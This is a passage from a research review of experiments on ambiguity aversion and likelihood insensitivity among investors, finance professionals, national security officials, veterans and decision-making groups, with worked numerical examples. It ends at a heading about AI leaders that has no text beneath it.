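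After correcting for noise, von Gaudecker and colleagues found no systematic change over time in ambiguity aversion or insensitivity. Aversion carried over fully from shares to temperatures, but insensitivity carried over less. As in the investor survey, aversion behaved like a lasting personal trait, while insensitivity depended partly on the topic.

The researchers sorted participants into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One type was close to neutral. Two were highly insensitive, one of them averse to ambiguity and the other slightly fond of it. The fourth type answered too erratically for the researchers to infer much about their attitudes. People in the near-neutral group were the most educated and the best with numbers, and they held the riskiest portfolios. Those in the averse group took the least financial risk. These differences in risk-taking remained after adjustment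 for wealth and attitude to known risks, so measured ambiguity attitudes help to predict how much financial risk people take.

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Willingness to Pay for Climate Mitigation* (Aydogan, Eddai and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from France, compared people's attitudes to climate ambiguity with how much they would pay to limit climate change. The results suggest that ambiguity may lower the level of mitigation people prefer, although economic models that allow for ambiguity aversion recommend more mitigation.

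One possible explanation is that paying for mitigation is itself an ambiguous bet, with a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Insensitivity could add to the effect. Someone with an insensitivity index of 0.8 would treat a cut in the chance of serious damage from 50% to 30% as a cut of only four percentage points, and might reasonably question the cost. If either explanation is right, telling the public how uncertain the climate is could weaken support for mitigation, even though the same uncertainty helps to justify it.

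### Options traders and other finance professionals

Few studies of finance professionals separate attitudes to ambiguity from attitudes to risk. An early exception is *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights* (Fox, Rogers and Tversky, 1996), in which professional options traders priced some bets with known odds and others that depended on future share prices. They priced the bets with known odds at their expected value, but their prices for the share bets violated expected utility theory.

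In an invented example, a trader thinks that a share is equally likely to end up in each of three price ranges, and a bet pays $100 if the share ends up in a range that the bet covers. The trader values a bet on one range at $45, on two ranges at $60 and on all three at $100. The first range therefore adds $45, the second only $15 and the third $40. In this pattern, called likelihood insensitivity, making a gain possible or certain matters much more than making a possible gain more likely. The traders studied priced known odds correctly, so they can't simply have been bad at valuing chances.

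Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to the traders' judgements of probability. People often assign probabilities to the parts of an event that add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole. A trader might give each of two price ranges a 40% chance, but give only a 60% chance to the price falling in either one. Such a trader would overvalue bets on single ranges even while weighing every stated probability correctly. The method that cancels out beliefs can't detect this, because it assumes that each person's probabilities add up. The apparent ambiguity attitudes of physicians and investors may therefore partly reflect mistakes in their beliefs.

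Later work on professionals also points to beliefs. In *Irrational Beliefs May Drive the Disposition Effect*, Qiu, van de Kuilen and colleagues studied why investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Finance professionals received an imaginary asset worth €16 that would rise or fall by €8 in each of two periods. A good asset had a 75% chance of rising each time, and a bad one 25%. One group knew that their asset was equally likely to be good or bad, while the other did not know the proportions of good and bad assets.

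After one rise, an asset that began with even odds of being good is 75% likely to be good, so its chance of rising again is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

The professionals' matching probabilities were much closer to 50%, so they seemed to learn too little from the first result. This would make them undervalue winners and overvalue losers. The share who sold the asset after a rise and kept it after a fall was almost the same with known odds (34%) as with unknown odds (35%). An explanation based on ambiguity attitudes requires these people to be averse to uncertainty about the type of asset after a gain and attracted to it after a loss, but only 7% of them were. Experienced professionals and traders did no better than the rest.

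The two groups also valued the asset similarly, so there was no sign that unknown odds alone deterred the professionals. But each participant saw only one version of the asset, and earlier work on comparative ignorance suggests that this design weakens ambiguity aversion. The result therefore doesn't show that professionals would be neutral if they could choose between the two versions.

Another experiment measured how private bankers and fund managers treat gains and losses. They were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, and less loss averse than participants in laboratory studies usually are. A substantial minority concentrated on gains and largely ignored losses. These findings are about risk, so they are not evidence about attitudes to ambiguity.

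### What learning and expertise change

Experts differ from other people in education, income and much else, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of knowledge. In *Learning under ambiguity*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) instead varied how much the same people knew. They asked 64 finance students in Rotterdam to price options on shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Each option paid €20 depending on whether the share rose by more than 0.5%, fell by more than 0.5% or did neither on its 21st trading day.

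The students did not know which companies they were betting on. They had no information about some shares, and saw the first five or the first 20 daily returns for others. The researchers used a different share in each condition so that students could not carry information over.

| | No information | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily returns shown | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Insensitivity | Median 0.32 | No significant change | Median 0.19 |
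| Pessimism (the aversion index) | Close to zero | Slightly more optimistic | Close to zero |

A student with an insensitivity index of 0.32 who is neither pessimistic nor optimistic would ask €3.20 more for two separate options, one paying on a rise and one on little change, than for a single option covering both events. With an index of 0.19, the difference would be €1.90. A month of data thus removed about two fifths of the distortion, but the researchers detected no reduction after a week of data.

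The size of the improvement is uncertain. In one analysis, a month of data roughly halved insensitivity, from 0.35 to 0.18. When the researchers included answers that broke a basic rule of consistency, insensitivity fell only from 0.38 to about 0.30. The final version, *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes*, reports that students' beliefs were close to the true frequencies, but substantial departures from expected utility remained even when they had the most information.

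Students who were more pessimistic than others when they had no information were usually still more pessimistic after seeing a month of data (correlation 0.68). This is consistent with the surveys, in which Dutch investors who knew more about finance were less insensitive but not significantly less averse, and non-investors were more insensitive than investors but equally averse. The actuaries in Berlin also disliked an unknown mix of cards as much as students did.

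Expertise therefore seems to reduce insensitivity, at least in familiar fields, and to leave aversion mostly unchanged. However, some evidence suggests that aversion also falls with familiarity. Baillon and colleagues cite five earlier studies, including Heath and Tversky's, in which people were less pessimistic about sources of uncertainty they knew better, and the Dutch investors showed slightly more aversion for the world index than for a familiar share. The results may differ because Heath and Tversky's participants mostly backed their own predictions, for which they could take credit, while the investors and finance students bet on events the researchers had chosen.

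If knowledge lowers insensitivity but not aversion, it should make ambiguous long shots less attractive. Someone with an aversion index of 0.17 and an insensitivity index of 0.8 prefers ambiguity whenever the likelihood is below about 39%. If insensitivity falls to 0.4, that threshold drops to 29%, and at 0.2 it drops to 8%. An expert could therefore turn down a vague one-in-five chance that a novice would take, even though both have the same aversion index.

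This kind of learning requires a record of past outcomes. The finance students had 20 past returns for each share, whereas the physicians faced a disease only a few months old. Expertise may do little to reduce insensitivity about an event that has never happened.

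## Survey experiments with national security officials

National security officials often deal with events that have no record of past outcomes, and they seldom receive exact odds. American intelligence analysts mostly express likelihood in words, using a scale that runs from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certainly". If the seven terms on that scale divide the range from 0% to 100% equally, "likely" covers about 57% to 71%. Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. An official may therefore read that a country is "likely" to be building a weapon and that analysts have "low confidence" in that judgement.

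Military advice can be even vaguer. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success", but he did not say whether the improvement would be worth the cost.

### Words and numbers

Defenders of verbal estimates worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is, which encourages officials to act on it. Ambiguity aversion could have the same effect, because people who dislike vague odds should be more willing to act on precise ones. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether precise estimates make officials more willing to act, using 208 officials at the US National War College and 199 at Air University, another military college. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and the rest were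 foreign officers or civilians from agencies such as the State Department and intelligence services. More than 95% of those invited took part, so self-selection is less of a problem than in most studies of senior people.

The War College officials read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and help for local forces fighting insurgents. Each proposal came in a pessimistic, a neutral or an optimistic version. The researchers randomly assigned officials to see all the estimates either in words or in percentages. Officials then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. The Air University officials saw only the neutral version of the hostage rescue proposal. The researchers also gave the full set of proposals to 1,458 members of the public online.

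| | Change in support for acting when estimates were in numbers |
|---|---|
| War College, all proposals | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| War College, neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| Air University, neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Public, all proposals | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |
| Public, neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers made people more cautious, the opposite of what ambiguity aversion predicts. At Air University, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11, each a change of about half a standard deviation. The War College officials were also more open to gathering information when they saw numbers, though the effect was smaller.

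However, the evidence that numbers affect officials' support for action comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue. Numbers did not clearly change War College officials' support for the drone strike (−0.08) or the aid plan (+0.09). One significant result among nine combinations of proposal and version would be weak evidence on its own, but the Air University result makes it more credible.

The main difficulty is that officials may have taken the words to mean different odds than the researchers intended. The table compares the percentages in the neutral hostage rescue with the words' typical meanings, as found by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz in a 1990 review of earlier studies.

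| Estimate | Word | Percentage shown | Typical meaning of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If they are, the raid can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers will die or suffer wounds | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians will die or suffer wounds | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| If the raid fails, the captors will kill the hostages | Almost certain | 95% | 86% |

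For officials who saw percentages, the chance of a successful rescue was 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. For someone who gave the words their typical meanings, it was 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 59%, and the chance of harming civilians was less than half as large. That person had good reason to support the raid more, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. (Officials who saw words also saw the seven terms laid out on a scale, which may have limited this effect.)

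The odds involved also make misreading a better explanation than ambiguity seeking. People usually avoid ambiguity about moderately likely gains, such as this rescue, and about unlikely losses, such as the harm to civilians. If officials followed this pattern, they should have supported the vague version less. The two versions also differed less in ambiguity than a container with known contents and one with unknown contents do, because both included a warning that the estimates were subjective and that analysts had incomplete information.

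Numbers had a different effect when officials made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the War College officials judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Answers given in percentages averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for answers given in words, and their average squared error was 14% larger. This gap in error shrank to 6% when Friedman and colleagues scored the words by their typical meanings, and it was not significant among the more accurate half of the officials. A percentage may therefore make the official who receives it more cautious, even when the analyst who wrote it was overconfident.

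### Probability and confidence

An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election may have seen many polls that show a tie, or may know nothing about the race. The probability is the same, but the analyst has a much better basis for it in the first case. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that official statements of confidence mix up three things:

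- Reliability of the evidence is how little an estimate depends on what the analyst assumed before seeing any evidence about the case.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how far sensible analysts could disagree. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.
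- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might change with further work. An estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 has little solid evidence behind it, but a few more weeks of study would probably not change it much.

Unreliable evidence and disagreement are close to what Ellsberg meant by ambiguity. Responsiveness to new information is different, because it gives even an ambiguity-neutral official a reason to wait. Suppose a rescue is worth +1 if the hostages are at the compound and −1 if they aren't, and there is a 60% chance they are there. Acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Suppose also that another week of surveillance will change the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. An official who waits, and acts only if the estimate rises to 90%, can expect 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth twice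 as much as acting now, provided the hostages don't move in the meantime, but it would add nothing if the estimate were going to stay at 60%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested all three parts on 223 officials at the National War College in August 2016. The officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported plot. Each case gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. For example, the chance that the hostages were at the compound was either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied, independently and at random, whether analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed and whether their assessment could change.

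Officials supported action more when the probability was higher, when analysts disagreed less and when new information was unlikely to matter. Reliable evidence narrowly missed the 5% threshold (p = 0.06). Average support for waiting, on a seven-point scale, was as follows:

| | New information could change the estimate | New information probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
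| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When new information could help, most officials wanted to wait, and disagreement made no significant difference. When new information was unlikely to help, disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.70 points (p < 0.001). This is the best sign of ambiguity aversion in the surveys of national security officials, because the stated probability was no lower on average and officials had little to learn by waiting.

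This evidence is not conclusive, because officials may have expected the analysts to settle their differences by talking, or may have thought the true probability was lower than the stated one when analysts disagreed. Disagreement also made officials expect more political trouble, so some may have been thinking about how to defend the decision.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that vague words increased support for the hostage rescue. But a word such as "likely" lets readers fill in the odds themselves, perhaps without noticing, while a statement that analysts disagree draws attention to what nobody knows. Such a statement may work like the effect Craig Fox and Amos Tversky described, in which people avoid ambiguity more when a comparison makes them feel ignorant. Officials might therefore tolerate ambiguity unless someone points it out to them.

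Two presidential decisions show how hard it is to infer leaders' attitudes to ambiguity from their choices. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because the agency hadn't found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack. Four years later, Obama approved the raid on bin Laden's compound although senior CIA officials disagreed widely about how likely he was to be there. These choices don't establish that Bush disliked ambiguity more than Obama did, because the situations also differed. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the reactor was years away from producing material for weapons, so Bush could wait with little risk. Bin Laden might have left at any time, and the analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more.

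### How often officials are right

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how well officials judge probabilities. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 assessments during courses at four military colleges. About three quarters were military officers. Each judged 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. (The data include a War College class from 2015 that also took part in the comparison of words and numbers, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

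Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The table compares them with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with 775 members of the public who took the same survey as one War College class.

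| Probability stated | True for officials | True for tournament forecasters | True for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with the tournament forecasters is only rough because they answered different questions. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that their average squared error (Brier score) was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Moving every answer closer to 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

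About two minutes of training improved officials' scores. In the experiment, 689 officials were randomly assigned to first read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't read it (lower is better), mostly because their answers were less extreme, averaging 23 percentage points from 50% instead of 28. They still did worse than someone who always answered 50%, and nobody took a second survey, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

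Officials who answered in words instead of percentages were also overconfident, so percentages did not cause the overconfidence. Statements these officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

These were quick survey answers, and formal analysis can be much better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. So an intelligence agency may give cautious estimates to officials whose own first impressions are far too certain.

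### Overconfidence and perceived ambiguity

Overconfident officials perceive less ambiguity than there is. An official who is 95% sure that a plan will work may therefore act boldly despite disliking ambiguity.

Likelihood insensitivity can partly offset overconfidence, although it distorts accurate beliefs. The surveys didn't measure officials' ambiguity attitudes, but suppose an official has the indexes from the first section's worked example, 0.4 for insensitivity and 0.1 for aversion. They would treat an ambiguous event they think 90% likely as if it had a known 69% chance, which is much closer to the 57% of such statements that were true. They would treat an event they think 10% likely as if it had a known 21% chance, which is closer to the observed 32%.

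The 32% figure depends on the mix of true and false statements in the surveys, so it also does not show that every real event an official calls 10% likely has a one-in-three chance. Among statements about very rare events, far fewer of those rated at 10% would be true.

Friedman found another bias that could affect attempts to measure ambiguity attitudes. For each of 280 pairs of opposite statements, one group judged the probability of one statement and another group judged the other. In one pair, the statements were that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 and that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should total about 100%, but they totaled 110%. If an ambiguity-neutral official held both inflated beliefs, their matching probabilities would also total 1.10. The aversion index would be 1 − 1.10 = −0.10, so the official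 would wrongly appear ambiguity seeking. An official who had to bet on both versions might notice the inconsistency, so the error could be smaller in practice.

### Politicians, soldiers and central bankers

Direct measures of ambiguity attitudes among people who hold public power are very rare. The 43 climate negotiators in Berger and Bosetti's experiment seem to be the only serving policymakers tested with Ellsberg bets. There appear to be no comparable measures for elected politicians, senior military officers or central bankers.

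Studies of politicians and future officers have used known odds instead. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports that politicians broke the rules of expected utility, but were less risk averse about gains and less risk seeking about losses than students. A team led by Peter Loewen asked 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel to choose between two programmes against a disease. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers*, their choices depended on whether the question described the results as lives saved or as deaths, although the odds were the same. *Risk preferences in future military leaders* found that US Army cadets at West Point were risk averse on average in hypothetical choices. We can learn little about ambiguity from these studies, since Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between attitudes to risk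 and attitudes to ambiguity.

Two studies measured ambiguity attitudes in people with military experience. Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences*, relied on a lottery that sent about a quarter of Turkish conscripts to a region where the army was fighting Kurdish insurgents. In 2019 they asked 2,502 former conscripts to choose between sure sums and bets on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag, where the mix of colours was either known or unknown. The prize was slightly more than a month's minimum wage, though only two participants received any money.

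About 71% of participants were ambiguity neutral, 18% averse and 11% seeking. The neutral share is probably too high, because the sure sums rose in large steps and anyone who always chose the bet, or always chose the sure sum, was counted as neutral. Service in the conflict zone raised the neutral share by 8.5 percentage points, lowered the seeking share by 5.1 points, and raised the share who liked known risks by 5.5 points. Combat service seems to make people more willing to take known risks but not more ambiguity seeking. Commanders may differ from conscripts, who follow orders.

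Jia, Ruderman and colleagues (2023), in *Neural valuation of rewards and punishments in posttraumatic stress disorder*, offered 58 male combat veterans choices between a sure $5 and uncertain amounts of up to $120, for both gains and losses. Veterans with more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress were more averse to ambiguity about losses, but not about gains. When the researchers measured the same men on two days, the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.36 for attitudes to ambiguity, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for attitudes to known risks. A single session would therefore be a poor guide to a particular commander's or minister's attitude to ambiguity.

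## Experiments on group decisions and on being watched

Leaders seldom decide alone. A chief executive answers to a board, a head of government needs the support of a cabinet, and others judge both afterwards. Most of the studies so far measured one person at a time. If discussion or scrutiny changes how people respond to ambiguity, those results could be a poor guide to what a board or cabinet will do.

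### Talking it over with a partner

In *Ambiguity Attitudes: An Experimental Investigation* (2012), Charness, Karni and Levin tested whether people can persuade each other to give up an ambiguity attitude. They showed 272 students in California six envelopes, each holding 36 slips of paper. The students knew the number of red slips, which rose from 9 to 14 across the envelopes, but not how the rest were split between green and blue. For each envelope they bet on a colour of their choice and could win $10.

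An ambiguity-neutral person with no reason to expect more green slips than blue should bet on green or blue when there are fewer than 12 red slips, and on red when there are more. The researchers classed students as ambiguity-averse if they bet on red at 11 red slips or fewer, and as ambiguity-seeking if they still avoided red at 13. Students who fitted no pattern, for example because they switched back and forth, counted as inconsistent.

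The researchers then put the students in pairs, with a neutral student in each pair where possible. Partners talked, and then each placed their own bets again. In some sessions, each partner's prize rose by $1.25 if the two made the same choice for all six envelopes.

| | Alone | After talking, no bonus | After talking, bonus for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| Averse | 8% | 9% | 11% |
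| Seeking | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | 20% | 16% | 15% |

Neutral students persuaded ambiguity seekers more often than the reverse, with 22 students switching from seeking to neutral and 9 from neutral to seeking (p = 0.019). Inconsistent students also tended to become neutral, though this result is borderline (p = 0.083). Students switched between averse and neutral about equally often in each direction, with 9 averse students becoming neutral and 10 neutral students becoming averse.

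Charness and colleagues conclude that talking had no effect unless a bonus gave partners an incentive to persuade each other. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Without the bonus, 11 students moved from ambiguity seeking to ambiguity neutral and 5 moved the other way. With the bonus, the figures were 11 and 4. The first difference isn't statistically significant, but it is almost the same size as the second. The bonus clearly increased agreement, from 31% of pairs to 84%.

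The bonus probably produced some of that agreement. The researchers set it low enough that nobody should have changed a single bet just to earn it, but it applied to all six envelopes once the partners agreed on everything. For example, a neutral student whose partner bets on red from 11 slips upwards loses about 7 cents on average by copying the partner, because one of the six bets gets worse, but gains about 44 cents in bonus. Both partners therefore had a reason to give way even if they weren't convinced, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of persuasion than their number.

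Aversion was also less common than at the Paris climate conference, where more than half of the participants avoided the unknown urn. Suspicion seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers made another 132 students bet on red or on one particular other colour, about 24% were averse. The likelihood of winning may matter too, because a one-in-three chance is close to the point where the person in the first section's worked example switches from seeking ambiguity to avoiding it.

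### What voting does by itself

Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014), in *Group decisions under ambiguity*, had people decide alone, alone after a discussion with two others, or jointly in groups of three. Groups, and individuals who had talked with others, were more often neutral toward ambiguity than individuals who had not. Both aversion and seeking became less common, whereas in the California experiment only seeking did. According to Charness and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the study, 35% to 39% of individuals were averse, 28% to 34% neutral and 25% to 31% seeking, depending on the bet. The shift toward neutrality was significant, but the overall pattern after discussion was much the same.

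A group can become more neutral than its members without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 40% of people are averse, 30% neutral and 30% seeking, and that committees of three people picked at random follow their middle member. A committee is averse only if at least two of its members are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

By the same calculation, 22% of committees are ambiguity seeking, which leaves 43% neutral, compared with 30% of individuals. This can't explain why Keck and colleagues' participants became more neutral when they decided alone after a discussion, but it could explain some of the difference between groups and individuals.

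Voting favours whatever most members already prefer, so it doesn't always push toward neutrality. In Paris, 57.5% of participants avoided the unknown urn, and by the same formula about 61% of three-person committees drawn from them would avoid it.

*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) separates the effects of discussion and voting on choices with known odds. When a problem had a demonstrably right answer, discussion made choices more rational. When it was more a matter of judgement, only the voting procedure had an effect, and it did not always make choices more rational. Whether a board can argue its members out of ambiguity aversion may therefore depend on whether they see it as a mistake or a preference. To persuade them, someone has to offer an argument like Raiffa's coin toss, and the others have to accept it as decisive.

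### Deciding for other people

Groups can also become more averse to ambiguity. Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, studied 447 students in Germany, who chose between a known 45% chance of €20 and a bet on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. Anyone who preferred the known chance to a bet on either colour counted as ambiguity-averse. Such a person turns down at least one bet with better odds, because one of the two colours must have at least an even chance.

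Each student chose once for themselves and once as a member of a group of three, whose members all received the same payment. Group members never talked to each other. Some groups decided by majority vote, while in others a random draw gave the decision to one member or split it between two. Students made their choices before they knew whether they would be drawn. The shares below come from the 418 students with consistent preferences.

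| How the group decided | Averse alone | Averse in the group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Two members, picked at random | 40% | 58% | <0.001 |
| One member, picked at random | 48% | 54% | 0.12 |

Students who might have to impose a choice on someone else became more cautious about unknown odds, but those who only voted did not. Levati and colleagues think the students feared being blamed. If so, the effect should have been strongest where one member decided everything, but it was weaker there than where two did. They suggest that having one member with no say in the outcome may be enough to produce the effect.

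Other studies found little difference between groups and individuals. *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment* (Brunette, Cabantous and Couture, 2015) studied 60 students. The share who were ambiguity averse rose from 43.3% to 46.6% in groups, while students chose the unambiguous option slightly less often on average. Neither change was significant, although the paper reports that people tend to be more ambiguity averse in groups. Levati and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Robin Keller and two co-authors, in which pairs named hypothetical prices for ambiguous bets and showed no conclusive difference from individuals.

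### Fear of being judged

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations of ambiguity aversion in five experiments, including that people suspect the odds are rigged against them and that they expect to blame themselves later. For choices between money lotteries, the results supported only the explanation that people expect others to evaluate their decision and so choose the option that is easiest to justify. People avoided ambiguity more when others would see the outcome and the contents of the ambiguous container.

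This extends the credit-and-blame account of the competence effect from the bettor's own feelings to the judgment of an audience. In 2008, Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker published three experiments on the effect of an audience. In the first, 41 students made a hypothetical choice between an even chance of €15 and an ambiguous chance of €16. Some first had to write down their name and email address in case an economist wanted them to explain their choice. Of these students, 79% chose the known odds, compared with 50% of the others.

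Their main experiment removed the audience's ability to judge for half of the 140 participants. The prizes were two films on DVD, equally popular overall, though most people strongly preferred one of them. Each participant privately assigned one film to the symbol X and the other to O, drew a card from one of two stacks, and rolled a die to select a symbol on the card. They took home the film assigned to that symbol. Cards in the known stack had three Xs and three Os, while those in the ambiguous stack had an unknown mix. Half of the participants had told the experimenter which film they wanted. The rest had not, so only they knew whether they had won or lost.

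| | Chose the known stack, preference announced | Chose the known stack, preference secret |
|---|---|---|
| Both stacks at the same price | 65% | 33% |
| Ambiguous stack 50 cents cheaper | 43% | 17% |

Keeping the preference secret reduced the share who chose known odds by about 31 percentage points. Ambiguity aversion disappeared, and most people took the ambiguous stack, perhaps out of curiosity. Suspicion can't easily explain the difference, because the experimenters had nothing to gain from either film and participants assigned the symbols themselves.

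Of the 40 people who kept their preference secret, were not indifferent between the films and chose the ambiguous stack, 26 said afterwards that they had won the film they wanted, though only about half should have. Some may have been saving face. Others may have persuaded themselves that they preferred the film they got, in which case secrecy reduced their disappointment as well as hiding the loss from others.

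In the third experiment, 63 people bet for €15 in small groups, knowing that the experimenter would read out their decisions. About 73% chose the known urn. The half who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation were willing to pay €2.91 more for the known bet than for the ambiguous one, compared with €1.28 more for the other half. The higher scorers also chose the known urn more often (78% against 68%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

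These experiments were small, with 30 or 40 people in each cell of the table above. The prizes were small too, as the average participant valued the films only about €2.20 apart. Dutch entrepreneurs who took part online, with nobody in the room, were still averse to ambiguity. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker would reply that an imagined audience is enough to cause the aversion, and that in an ordinary experiment the researcher always knows who has lost. They may be right, but that reply makes the theory hard to refute.

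Fear of judgement is also unlikely to be the only cause of ambiguity avoidance. Yiu (2022) repeated part of the work of Curley, Yates and Abram (1986) with 804 Americans online and found support for evaluation by others as a cause. However, anticipated regret received about equal support, and suspicion of a rigged bet was also supported. The original experiments had found an effect only for evaluation by others.

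### A threshold game with 1,500 Spaniards

Groups sometimes have to pool their efforts without knowing how much is enough, as when countries cut emissions to avoid a climate tipping point. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using a game with a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain.

Players were in groups of five, and each had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. They decided privately how much to give toward better security, which would cost either €5 or €10 in total. If the group gave enough, the chance of losing everything fell from 90% to 10%. In the baseline version, players knew these odds and that the two costs were equally likely. In other versions, players weren't told how likely each cost was, or were told only that the chance of loss was "at most" 20% with enough security and "at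 least" 80% without it, or both.

The researchers derived their prediction from maxmin preferences, under which people judge each option by its worst plausible probability. Suppose the other four players have given €8 in total and you value money in proportion to its amount. With known odds, giving €2 gives you a 90% chance of keeping €3, worth €2.70. Giving nothing gives you a 50% chance of keeping €5, worth €2.50, so contributing is barely worthwhile. When both the cost of security and the odds are ambiguous, a maxmin player assumes that security costs €10 and that the thief always succeeds without it. Giving €2 then gives you an 80% chance of keeping €3, worth €2.40, and giving nothing is worth zero, so ambiguity should raise contributions.

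Ambiguity did not detectably change how much players gave. They gave €2.72 on average, and the three ambiguous versions differed from the baseline by −€0.10, −€0.02 and +€0.02. The standard error was about €0.10, so the experiment would probably have detected a change of €0.30.

Maxmin is an extreme assumption, and a milder one predicts a much smaller advantage from contributing. The average American in the household survey put a weight of 0.56 on the worst case and 0.44 on the best. With those weights and full ambiguity, giving €2 is worth about €2.66 and giving nothing is worth €2.20. The advantage of contributing is therefore €0.46, compared with €0.20 under known odds and €2.40 under maxmin.

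The game also left little room for contributions to increase, because five average contributions add up to €13.60, already more than the highest possible cost. The instructions never pointed out that anything was unknown, so participants may have overlooked a phrase like "at least", as national security officials perhaps overlooked vague words.

Players' expectations of one another predicted contributions far better. Players contributed 17 cents more for each extra euro they expected from the rest of the group, and adding these expectations to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 7% to 39%. Players may partly have been projecting their own generosity onto others, so this does not prove that expectations drove contributions.

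The average was zero, but one difference ran against the prediction. When both the cost and the odds were ambiguous, players who had shown ambiguity aversion in a separate task gave less, relative to other players, than they did in the baseline version (p = 0.015). A contribution, like paying for climate mitigation, is itself a bet with unknown odds.

Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers needn't worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change. A game with €5 at stake doesn't justify that conclusion. They themselves cite a 2011 experiment by Astrid Dannenberg and others in which uncertainty about the threshold made groups less successful at coordinating.

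### Boards, cabinets and dominant founders

Almost all of these participants were students or members of the public who met as equals, often as strangers, for about an hour. A board or cabinet has a head who may have picked the other members and can often replace them. Their dependence on the head could weaken the shift toward neutrality that Charness and Keck found. In the California sessions with a bonus, 24 neutral students abandoned neutrality after talking to their partners, and for many of them agreeing was profitable. A junior minister, or a director who owes the job to the chief executive, has a much stronger reason to agree than the $1.25 at stake for these students.

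The results on blame probably carry over better to officials and executives, because they decide for people who have no say and will hear about the outcome. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's study expected more political trouble from an operation when analysts disagreed about it. But fear of judgement pushes people toward the option that is easiest to defend to their audience. In the experiments with coloured balls, that is the option with known odds. An executive whose investors would forgive a failed gamble more readily than a missed opportunity might feel pressure to choose the ambiguous option, though none of these experiments varied what the audience wanted.

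A founder with a controlling share of the votes may escape much of this, because they don't have to persuade the board and can't easily lose the job. The company's choices may therefore follow one person's attitude to ambiguity more closely than a cabinet's choices would. Reputation still matters to founders, though, and may matter a great deal to some. The Chinese and Dutch studies tested founders on their own, and the group experiments didn't include any.

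The group experiments' main comparisons of ambiguous bets also used chances of winning between about one in four and one in two. They therefore can't show whether discussion would make groups less willing to take ambiguous bets when the chance of winning is low, which is when individuals are most inclined to seek ambiguity.

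## What the evidence predicts for AI leaders with a small chance of dominance

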